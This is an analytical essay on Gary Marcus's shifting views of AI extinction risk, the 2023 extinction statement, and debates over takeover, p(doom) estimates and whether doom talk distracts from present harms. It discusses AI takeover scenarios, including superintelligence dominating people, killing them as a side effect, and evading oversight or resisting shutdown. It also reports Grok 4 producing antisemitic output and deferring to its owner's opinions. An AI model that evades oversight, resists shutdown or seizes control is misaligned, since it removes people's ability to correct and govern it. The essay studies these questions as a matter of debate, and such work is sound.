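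An argument from unforeseeable moves can also become impossible to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling "unfalsifiable stories of doom", and complained that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to contain far more evidence. All three run an AI company and so have an interest in the answer, but they have a point. If every failure to find a method counts only as proof of human stupidity, no investigation could make extinction look less likely. Collier, who was not writing as an opponent of AI safety, also found the book full of "premises that aren't fully explained" in *More Was Possible*.

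Marcus reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his note introducing the review, Marcus placed the truth somewhere in between and advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He took the book's details seriously but judged its argument flawed for several reasons. A year later he still valued it as a call to take AI risk seriously and as entertaining science fiction, but called its account of how AI might extinguish humanity weak and unconvincing.

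In the post about Coxon, he also demanded more than he had before. Even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over the world and nobody could simply unplug them, he argued, someone would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he had never seen anyone in the Doomer camp do that with any sophistication. He is right that takeover and annihilation are separate steps. But RAND, which is not a Doomer organisation, had described a physical means of annihilation sixteen months earlier, and the observatory had explained how an AI might get the chance to use it.

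Marcus asked for different amounts of proof in his two essays. In 2023 he was answering people who laughed at the subject, and he told them there was "no solid argument that the number is zero". In 2026 he was answering a man who had frightened millions of people, and he wanted a full account of how extinction would happen. Both demands are reasonable, but the lack of a scenario can only support a low probability of extinction, not a confident statement that it won't happen, because considering three familiar weapons, or just thinking about the question, would not reliably reveal a method if one existed.

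### LeCun's reassurance and the problem of side effects

Some people deny that AI would ever try to kill everyone. LeCun, who signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, argued in 2023 that nobody needed to worry about AI achieving dominance, and the psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed his argument. LeCun said that the smartest don't always win, compared future AI to a brilliant employee who doesn't want to run the company, and concluded that humans will always set the agenda.

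Marcus accepted the observation but called LeCun's argument circular. He wrote that engineers of course want to build AI that is like the helpful member of staff, but the question is whether they can. LeCun had assumed they could and then concluded that people would stay in charge. Marcus added that Meta, then LeCun's employer, couldn't even make language models that didn't invent facts.

LeCun's argument has an unsupported premise, but it isn't strictly circular. Marcus fairly complains that LeCun gave no independent reason to think that engineers will succeed. The same complaint applies to Marcus's own Big Think talk about paper clips, which relied on much the same hope. By 2023 Marcus had become more cautious, writing that "we haven't a clue" whether very smart machines would dominate people.

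The dispute was still going in late 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, and Pinker responded with a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) replied to them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. The following month, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose themes include altruism and "the difference between AI safety and AI doom."

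Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could die as a side effect of something else a machine was doing, even if it had no malice or will to dominate. Passenger pigeons once lived across eastern North America in their billions, but by 1914 they were extinct because hunters wanted meat and farmers wanted land. Hardly anyone had set out to exterminate them. The example shows that the absence of malice is not much protection, though it doesn't show that the same would happen to humanity, since people are far more adaptable than the pigeons, which bred in huge colonies that were easy to find.

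RAND's researchers reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote that extinction by any of their routes would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Heating the planet that much, for example, would require deliberately making the gases on a huge scale and hiding this from human observers. Their reasoning holds as long as the observers can act on what they see. If AI systems already ran most of the world's industry and people could no longer overrule them, ruinous pollution could continue even if people saw it. Vermeer and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether people would still be in charge when the danger arose than about chemistry.

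Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would dominate people and harvest their atoms by default. In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Marcus called this a large assumption, "a possibility but not demonstrably a default". That seems right. To establish that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and not just that it could, Yudkowsky needs to show that nearly every goal engineers might accidentally give a machine would lead it to use up what people need to live, and that it would have no reason to leave them any of it. Marcus needs more than the fact that no machine has yet shown malice, because the argument about side effects doesn't assume malice.

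### What changed after Grok 4

In July 2025, two months after the debate with Shapira, Marcus at least tripled his estimate, to "maybe 3%", in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. His estimate had been much lower a month earlier, and he raised it in reaction to Grok 4, a large language model from Musk's company xAI.

Musk had warned in 2014 that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Around that time, Grok was producing antisemitic abuse, admiration for Hitler and descriptions of sexual violence, and xAI struggled for days to stop it. The company attributed this to three small changes that had affected the whole system. Marcus inferred that xAI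 relied mainly on trial and error to make AI behave. Grok also sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering, including once for a question about pizza. Yet the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using it.

Marcus listed eleven things that might be needed "to really screw up the planet". They included a powerful person with worldwide reach, devoted followers, influence over governments and the flow of information, and an interest in military contracts. This person would be malicious or at least recklessly indifferent, and would have poor control over an AI that had a great deal of power but need not be very smart. Marcus thought Musk fitted the description. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots.

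In May Marcus had been reassured partly because AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon, but in July he realised that a human could supply the malice. The 2023 essay had already mentioned "the deliberate commands of a madman" and quoted a researcher's remark that one crazy leader with atomic bombs is enough for doom, but now Marcus could name a specific person who might play that role.

He kept his other premises. He still thought people were resourceful and both genetically and geographically diverse, and he was "still betting on Team Human". He considered Grok a long way from AGI and hardly smart enough to plan world domination. He also thought Musk had almost no chance of releasing a billion robots within the decade and was losing political influence. In his view, people also had time to prepare, and someone might have the sense to remove language models from military systems.

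But if those premises still held, it is hard to see how he got to 3%. A reckless billionaire makes a terrible accident more likely, but killing everyone, everywhere on Earth, is as hard as before. Marcus didn't explain how a badly built AI and a fleet of robots would reach them all, an omission he later criticised in Coxon. RAND's researchers had recently concluded that nobody could cause extinction by accident, whereas Marcus's essay ends with the fear that someone "could accidentally launch and spread an AI" that does "significant harm to the world", which falls short of extinction. His new evidence was a good reason to raise p(catastrophe), but a much weaker reason to raise p(doom).

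One could defend the higher figure by arguing that Marcus had been too confident before. An estimate below 1% for something nobody understands leaves little room for error, and a shock like Grok 4 might reasonably make a person less sure of all their assumptions. He didn't make that argument, but it fits his warning about poverty of the imagination better than the one he made.

### How soon, and how likely

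Marcus's first response to Coxon, *Two dire warnings* (2026), was milder than his second. In it, he disagreed about timing and thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but called Coxon's account of how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think "disconcerting (and plausible)". The next day he denied that AI would kill everyone by 2030, partly because machines were not yet superintelligent.

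Marcus's 2023 premise that nobody was close to super-smart machines has weakened more than any other. Since then, AI has gone from inventing newspaper articles to proving the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance, though great skill at mathematics is not the same as the ability to run a war or an economy. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Companies are trying to build some of these skills, since an agent that can work alone for weeks is worth a lot of money. Marcus can reasonably say that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, but the absence of superintelligence today doesn't justify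 the same confidence about 2040.

He also questioned whether people at AI companies know enough about the world beyond their technical work to predict its end. Josh Marshall agreed in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, comparing the exchange of probabilities among AI workers to a late-night student bull session in which people put numbers on things they can't measure. The complaint is reasonable, but Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has no special knowledge of epidemics or warfare either. If expertise in the means of killing matters most, the RAND study deserves more weight than anyone's p(doom), and RAND's researchers declined to give one.

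Marcus has been ambivalent about such estimates. In March 2023 he suggested 1% as a thought experiment, and that August he said only that the chance was neither 0% nor 100%. But he rejected the idea that a danger can be ignored because nobody can estimate it. He admired the AI researcher Katja Grace for arriving at 19% after a long calculation and then telling her audience not to give the figure much weight because she might change it tomorrow.

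People have since set his 3% beside much more alarming figures. These are about different things:

| Person | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | May 2025 | Extinction | Not stated | Less than 1% |
| Marcus | July 2025 | Extinction | Not stated | Maybe 3% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |

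Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave his figure in support of Coxon, in a post that Marcus reproduced. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His estimate is about three times Marcus's 3% if Marcus meant the next ten years. If the 3% covers a century, as in Marcus's 2023 definition, and the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 0.3% per decade, and Hubinger's figure is more than thirty times as high. A steady 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over the century.

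Hubinger and Marcus probably both think the risk will vary over time. Hubinger presumably expects most of it to come when superintelligence arrives, which he thinks may be soon. Marcus expects superintelligence later, so his estimate for the next decade could be even lower than 0.3%, unless he thinks a reckless owner of AI that isn't very smart could cause extinction sooner.

Christiano helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover need not kill anyone, and he gave no number, so his warning can't be converted into a p(doom) without further assumptions. If the chance of takeover were 50% and 6% of takeovers killed everyone, the probability of extinction by takeover would be 3%, the same as Marcus's figure.

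So a person could share both Christiano's alarm and Marcus's p(doom). Marcus doesn't share the alarm, because he also denies that machines will try to take over any time soon. But many people who worry about AI are closer to that combination than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests. As Collier points out, safety advocates broadly agree that a superintelligence could come to dominate the world, but disagree much more about whether it would then kill everyone.

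## Why he did not sign the extinction statement

Marcus does not seem to have published an explanation of why he did not sign the extinction statement. The closest thing is an interview with the news agency AFP, Jammot's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), published on 4 June, five days after the statement. The article reports that he had not signed and gives his opinion of extinction risk, but none of the remarks it quotes connect the two. It is also unclear whether the organisers asked him to sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that they first showed the statement to a few prominent AI experts, and that it then went to the big laboratories.

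### What he told AFP

The headline goes further than Marcus did. In the fullest version of the interview, in the Taipei Times, he said he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because "the scenarios are not that concrete". He did find one disaster plausible, an early version of his later story in which criminals manipulate the markets and the US wrongly blames Russia. This version ended in nuclear war. He added, "Extinction? I don't know."

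Marcus was more worried about democracy and poorly controlled AI systems than about extinction. He also thought that kinds of AI not yet invented might do a lot of good in science, medicine and care of the elderly. But he thought people were not ready for the harm that would come first. He wanted serious regulation and did not trust the big companies, which he described as "not necessarily interested in the rest of us".

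Marcus said he was not very worried about extinction because the danger wasn't near and nobody had described it concretely. AFP also paraphrased him as thinking that society should pay attention to real dangers instead of far-fetched ones. He may also have disliked the idea of signing alongside the heads of three leading AI companies, since he asked why anyone who believed in existential risk would work on AI. This is a guess, because he never gave it as a reason for not signing.

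### Three claims in one sentence

The statement makes three claims: AI carries some risk of extinction, reducing that risk should be a global priority, and the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war.

Marcus had accepted the first claim in March. He opened his essay on mediocre AI risk by asking whether AI would kill everyone and answering, "I don't know, and you don't either." He called Hinton's phrase "not inconceivable" exactly right and applied it both to some of Yudkowsky's long-term scenarios and to his own short-term ones. He also wrote that the probability was not zero, and any probability above zero is a risk.

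The phrase "at least for now" does not contradict the statement either, because the statement gives no date. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety described the danger as coming from "advanced, future AI systems". In March, Marcus had agreed with Hinton that people could reasonably worry already about things that would not happen in the next year or two. Many of the signatories probably also thought the danger was distant. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the statement, believed that most did.

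The second claim is harder to compare with his earlier views. In March he wanted people to get serious about AI immediately, whether it came "at number one or number 10" on a list of the world's dangers. But he was writing about AI as a whole, including misinformation and how it might help terrorists, while the statement is a call to prioritize preventing a single outcome, extinction.

His complaint about vague scenarios has more force here than against the first claim. A government that fears a pandemic can watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines. In 2023 nobody could give it an equally clear list of measures against extinction from AI, which made the priority hard to act on. Still, one can make a problem a priority in order to find out what to do about it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies that could reduce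 the risks.

In the third claim, "alongside" can mean that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war or that it deserves the same rank. Marcus had no reason to object to the first meaning, since he had warned in March that terrorists using language models could cause a nuclear war or deliberately spread pathogens worse than Covid.

The organisers seem to have meant that the risk from AI ranked close to those from pandemics and nuclear war. They headed their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks called for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into preventing nuclear war. Marcus had a reasonable objection. Pandemics have killed millions of people and two cities have suffered nuclear attacks, so experts have a fairly good idea of how the next disaster of either kind might happen. Hendrycks argued that the public had not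 been thinking about pandemics before Covid. That may be true, but epidemiologists had been studying them for generations.

Marcus therefore seems to have objected to the statement's emphasis, and perhaps to the rank it gave extinction, but not to its truth. In March, however, he had called the ranking of risks "a bit of a red-herring". He wrote that current and future dangers were not "an either/or situation", and that criticising people for focusing on the wrong risks wasn't helping anybody. If AFP paraphrased him fairly, he was making that kind of criticism himself ten weeks later.

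His audience may explain the change. In March he was defending people who worried about AI against colleagues who thought they were being silly. By June the most powerful people in the industry supported the extinction warning and newspapers around the world had covered it, so he may have thought that the other dangers now needed an advocate. Replacing "extinction" with "catastrophe" would probably have removed most of his objection, because he had already argued for nearly everything in the revised sentence.

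### What a signature asserts

The statement can also be read more modestly, to mean only that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves serious attention. A person could sign it in that sense and still think extinction very unlikely.

The 1% chance of extinction that Marcus had floated in March shows why that argument might be persuasive. A 1% chance of losing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 82 million, which equals the minimum death toll he would later set for a catastrophe. At 0.1%, the expected loss is still 8.2 million, more than half of the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of Covid. Neither figure includes people not yet born.

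This calculation shows how bad the risk is, but not how much good it would do to make it a priority. Attention to a 1% risk is wasted if nobody knows how to reduce it. But an international effort that cut it to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives on average, a very good return on almost any budget. Marcus insisted that nobody knew the odds, and he could reply that all these numbers are invented, but not knowing whether a risk is 0.01% or 10% is a poor reason to leave it off the list.

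Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed on roughly this understanding. He later said he had thought long and hard about it and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He did not know the probability or the timescale, only that the risk was not zero and could prove very serious. He signed because he thought credible people should oppose the view, which he associated with LeCun, that there was no risk. Although Marcus did not sign, he had said much the same about the odds in March and would criticise LeCun's reassurances in August.

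The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a different reason, telling Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

The security expert Bruce Schneier held a view even closer to Marcus's, but he also signed. Two days after the statement came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, which all seemed to him to belong in the same category, and he thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". After seeing headlines about extinction in the New York Times and on the BBC, he admitted that he should have paid attention to that word and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

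The modest reading fits the words better, because calling something a risk doesn't imply that the risk is large. But Schneier's experience shows how little control people have over how their signatures are interpreted. Newspapers reported the statement as a warning from experts that AI could wipe out humanity, and probably few readers distinguished between signatories who expected this and those who thought it barely possible. Marcus had a similar experience after signing the pause letter, when he had to explain repeatedly that he did not think superintelligence was near. Avoiding a repeat of that would have been a sensible reason not to sign the extinction statement, but there is no evidence that it was his reason.

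### What the statement gained by naming no policy

Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words to unite experts who might disagree about the exact risks or how to prevent them. He thought a long list of proposed policies would have diluted the message, and he told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text. He also wanted to correct the impression that only "a handful of doomers" were worried, when many people in the field expressed concerns only in private.

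The strategy succeeded in attracting signatories. More than 350 people had signed when the statement appeared, including AI researchers, climate scientists, philosophers and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, all signed the statement.

The extinction statement's brevity made it harder for someone like Marcus to sign. He disliked part of the pause letter but could point to the rest of it, as he did when he endorsed its "spirit". The extinction statement was too short to allow this. The organisers had removed every detail that people might argue about, which made the word "extinction" hard to overlook or explain away, although Schneier, who read the statement in a hurry, did overlook it.

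Because the statement named no policy, signing it also committed nobody to anything. A company could sign it and start training a larger model the next day without contradicting it. Fortune's David Meyer thought this must have been a large part of its appeal to Altman and Amodei, since the statement makes their technology sound powerful and leaves their options open.

That is probably part of the explanation for Altman, but he could also have signed sincerely, believing that the danger was real and that a pause was a bad remedy. His complaint that the pause letter lacked technical nuance does not apply to the extinction statement, which did not call for a pause. A week before the statement came out, he and two other OpenAI executives had called for cooperation among the leading laboratories, more technical research and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.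 He also supported government licences for the makers of the largest models.

Hassabis had a fuller argument against the pause. He thought a six-month halt would not help because it would need the whole world, including China, to take part, and nobody could have monitored it. He also imagined a ten-year moratorium, during which chips and data centres would keep improving. When it ended, a talented programmer at home might have the power of a data centre, and far more people would be racing than the few already doing so. This last argument works better against a ten-year moratorium than against the six months in the letter, since hardware doesn't improve that much in half a year.

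Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite choices to Marcus. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that he refused to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but was happy to sign the extinction statement, which he saw as a statement of principles. He was glad at first that the letter existed, but came to regret having been glad. He thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement, and that for years critics have used it "as a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, claiming that all such people wanted a pause.

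Leaving out policy gave opponents less to attack, but it also made the agreement shallow. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reported that Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had not signed it. All three had signed the 2023 statement, while Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both. The executives may have had good objections to a prohibition, but the public could evidently learn little from their 2023 signatures about what they would accept in practice. Mowshowitz suggests asking the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the statement, because he thinks many people have become much worse on AI risk since then.

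### Why worried people build AI

Marcus asked people who believe in existential risk, "why are you working on this at all?" He called it "a pretty fair question", and it is fair to ask of the signatories who were building AI, but McKibben was not, and Hinton had just left Google. Signatories who build AI may be hypocritical or foolish, but the risk could still be real.

The argument is stronger as a challenge to the executives' sincerity. If they believed what they had signed, they were putting everyone's life at risk, and if they didn't, their warning was weak evidence. The executives have three standard replies.

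The first is that powerful AI will be safer in their hands than in anyone else's. Altman made a version of this argument to the Senate two weeks before the statement. *The AI apocalypse isn't what you should be worried about*, a newsletter post from the week of his testimony, quotes him as saying his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and "It's why we started the company."

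But every founder can give this reply. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared leaving AI to Google, and people who had become unhappy with OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Each new laboratory may have been more careful than earlier ones, but it also added a competitor.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a careful laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction if a rival builds superintelligence first and a 10% chance if it does so itself. If it has a one in three chance of winning, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds five percentage points to both figures, the risk rises to about 22%, which is higher than if the laboratory had stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people estimating them have a great deal of money at stake.

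The second reply is that people building AI have influence that outsiders lack. This is partly true. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023 to discuss regulation, and they probably could not have done so as private citizens. But insiders can also be less free to speak. Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak more freely, and Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private. If people keep quiet about a danger to preserve their influence, they need to show that they eventually use it.

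The third reply is that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Hassabis relied on this when he objected that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless. It can justify continuing to build the technology, but not building it as fast as possible. Every competitor can also make the same argument, and each may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, even though all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

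People who give this reply should therefore want a binding agreement. The pause letter had called for something close to that, with governments stepping in if necessary. Hassabis could answer that nobody could enforce it, a fair criticism in March 2023. But anyone who thinks only an enforceable agreement would help has a strong reason to spend time and money making one possible.

Another, simpler answer is that people can believe in a risk without expecting the disaster. Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist and thinks AI will probably go well if people have time to develop it properly. Someone with that view may think the possible cures and discoveries justify the gamble. Marcus was in no position to dismiss this reasoning entirely, since he thought AI might contribute to a nuclear war and still wanted research to continue because of what it could do for science and medicine. The main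 difficulty for the executives is that eight billion people would share the consequences and nobody has asked their permission, although a surgeon would ask a patient's before a risky operation.

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety described the statement as building on earlier letters, including the center's own one-sentence statement about extinction.

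Unlike the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement names a policy and lets people support it for different reasons. Extinction appears only in the introduction, last in a list that also includes economic obsolescence, lost liberties and threats to national security. A person with Marcus's views could sign it without expecting humanity to die out. The ban would also have few drawbacks if he is right that superintelligence is far away. Mowshowitz similarly argues that most of the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own account a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

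It is not clear whether Marcus signed. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter the Future of Life Institute sent soon after the statement's release, names about twenty of the best-known signatories. Marcus is not among them, but the list is too short to be strong evidence that he did not sign.

The record is clearer for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which appeared in March 2026 with the Future of Life Institute among its supporters. Marcus was not among the hundreds of individual endorsers listed that May. The list did include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, as well as Moshe Vardi, who had also signed the pause letter despite his objections to it.

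Marcus could have agreed with much of the declaration. It calls for chatbots to be tested before release, as drugs are, which is close to what he had proposed to the Senate in 2023. It also calls for independent oversight, labels on AI-made content and legal liability for developers, with criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. But it repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence almost word for word, and it includes a ban on legal personhood for AI and many other demands about work, family and faith. He may have objected to one of these, or never considered signing. No comment by him on either document has come to light.

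## Does talk of extinction distract from other harms or enrich AI companies?

Many critics of the extinction statement went further than Marcus, because they thought both that extinction was unlikely and that warning people about it did harm. Some said the warnings distracted the public from damage AI was already doing. Others said they distracted lawmakers from it, or made AI companies richer by advertising how powerful their products were. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. Marcus had little patience with such complaints in March 2023, but by September 2026 he was himself saying that the warnings made AI companies richer.

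### Who makes the complaint

When the extinction statement appeared, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing, like people who shout "hold me back!"

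Gebru made a similar charge at a conference in June 2023. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she saw talk of extinction as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. The journal Nature agreed in an editorial that month, which concluded, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people discuss risk in public, quotes and disputes that passage. Nature's editors thought such narratives encouraged nations to race each other, which brings companies investment, and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

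The complaint returned in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger supported him. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market launch that could value it at $2 trillion.

In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) thought letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it was a more immediate danger than the machines. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists had hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best. He thought the industry had spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else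 can understand, and now seemed to believe it. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks worth a huge share of society's resources.

Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was building large models at the time, and playing down future dangers could help it as much as a warning could help Anthropic. Both sides therefore have a financial motive, so finding one doesn't settle much.

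### How Marcus's view changed

In March 2023 Marcus refused to choose between present and future dangers. "There's enough risk to go around," he wrote, and he wanted "all hands on deck". In the same essay, he quoted a distinguished colleague who had asked whether the pause letter would "create unjustified fears of imminent AGI, superintelligence, etc?" Marcus replied that his own beliefs had not changed, which did not answer the colleague's question about what other people would believe.

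By June, when he spoke to AFP, Marcus wanted society to concentrate on realistic dangers. This was a fairly mild complaint about priorities. In 2026 he made a much more serious charge, which he reached indirectly over two days.

On 9 September Marcus recommended Coxon's statement to his readers, but complained that it included too little about current harms. Later that day he published his essay calling for a boycott of generative AI, citing Hubinger's warning as a reason to act. Marcus conceded that "some of this may just be marketing", but he thought the risks were real and that nobody had a plan for them. He described his own p(doom) as low and his "p(dystopia)" as high.

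The next day Marcus criticized the people giving the warnings. He wrote that ten years of "Doomer" talk had, on net, made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful", and he considered that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He thought Doomers were excellent at getting publicity, citing the bestsellers by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares, Coxon's thread, and the pause letter. He wrote that they had raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, but that none of the safety research they sponsored had produced a working solution to the core problem. He thought helping OpenAI and Anthropic might turn out to be among "the worst things humanity has ever done", and he gave Doomers a large part of the blame.

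Marcus had signed the pause letter, and he does not seem to have explained how his signature fits this account. He was right that the letter was partly meant to attract publicity. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *on the fli open letter*, someone who had helped with the letter wrote that one hope had been to create common knowledge that many people feared whatever came after GPT-4. Marcus had once credited the letter with raising awareness.

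Marcus could consistently sign a letter for its demands and decide three years later that campaigns like it had backfired. But if they did backfire, he was one of the better-known people who helped them, and he should acknowledge that in his account of the damage. The boycott essay is harder to reconcile with his charge than the signature is, because the essay and the charge came only a day apart. In the essay, he used an extinction warning from an Anthropic employee to persuade people to stop using products like Anthropic's. He evidently thought such a warning could drive away the companies' customers as well as attract investors.

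### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

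Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

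Participants then rated several kinds of outcome. They judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The doomsday headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines distract people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. This is what happened to them, compared with the control group:

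| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Change after doomsday headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Just missed |
| May | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
| June | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| June | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | No |
| June | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |
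| June | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about doomsday thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the larger study in June did not replicate this. The only clear result came in February, when the doomsday headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms too.

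In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale does not work well for comparing biased software with a threat to human survival.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of heavy coverage, because participants read only five headlines. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without choosing between them, while newspapers have limited front-page space and readers have limited time. Someone could be as worried about biased hiring software as before and still never hear about the latest case.

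American opinion in 2026 fits the experiments fairly well. Axios observed that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. The September panic added another worry to those they already had.

### What lawmakers did

Hoes and Gilardi's participants were members of the public, who don't decide which bills get a hearing. Legislators have small staffs and short sessions, and they hear far more from lobbyists than from survey participants. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and considers the effect on funding, regulators' attention and institutional agendas an open question.

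Talk of extinction reached the highest levels of government in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and Britain held an international AI Safety Summit that November. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the summit emphasised existential risk, but think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison is a little generous, since warming is already doing measurable damage.

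The paper's evidence from legislation is better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one bill in the debate that dealt with catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but the bills are public, so readers can check this evidence themselves.

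California and New York have since passed laws that do single out catastrophe. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law does much about biased hiring software or artists' copyright, so critics can fairly say that they put catastrophe first.

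But SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction. The law covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Marcus's own threshold for a catastrophe is more than a million times higher. His boycott essay lists AI-made pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers he worries about, so a law like this addresses his fears at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

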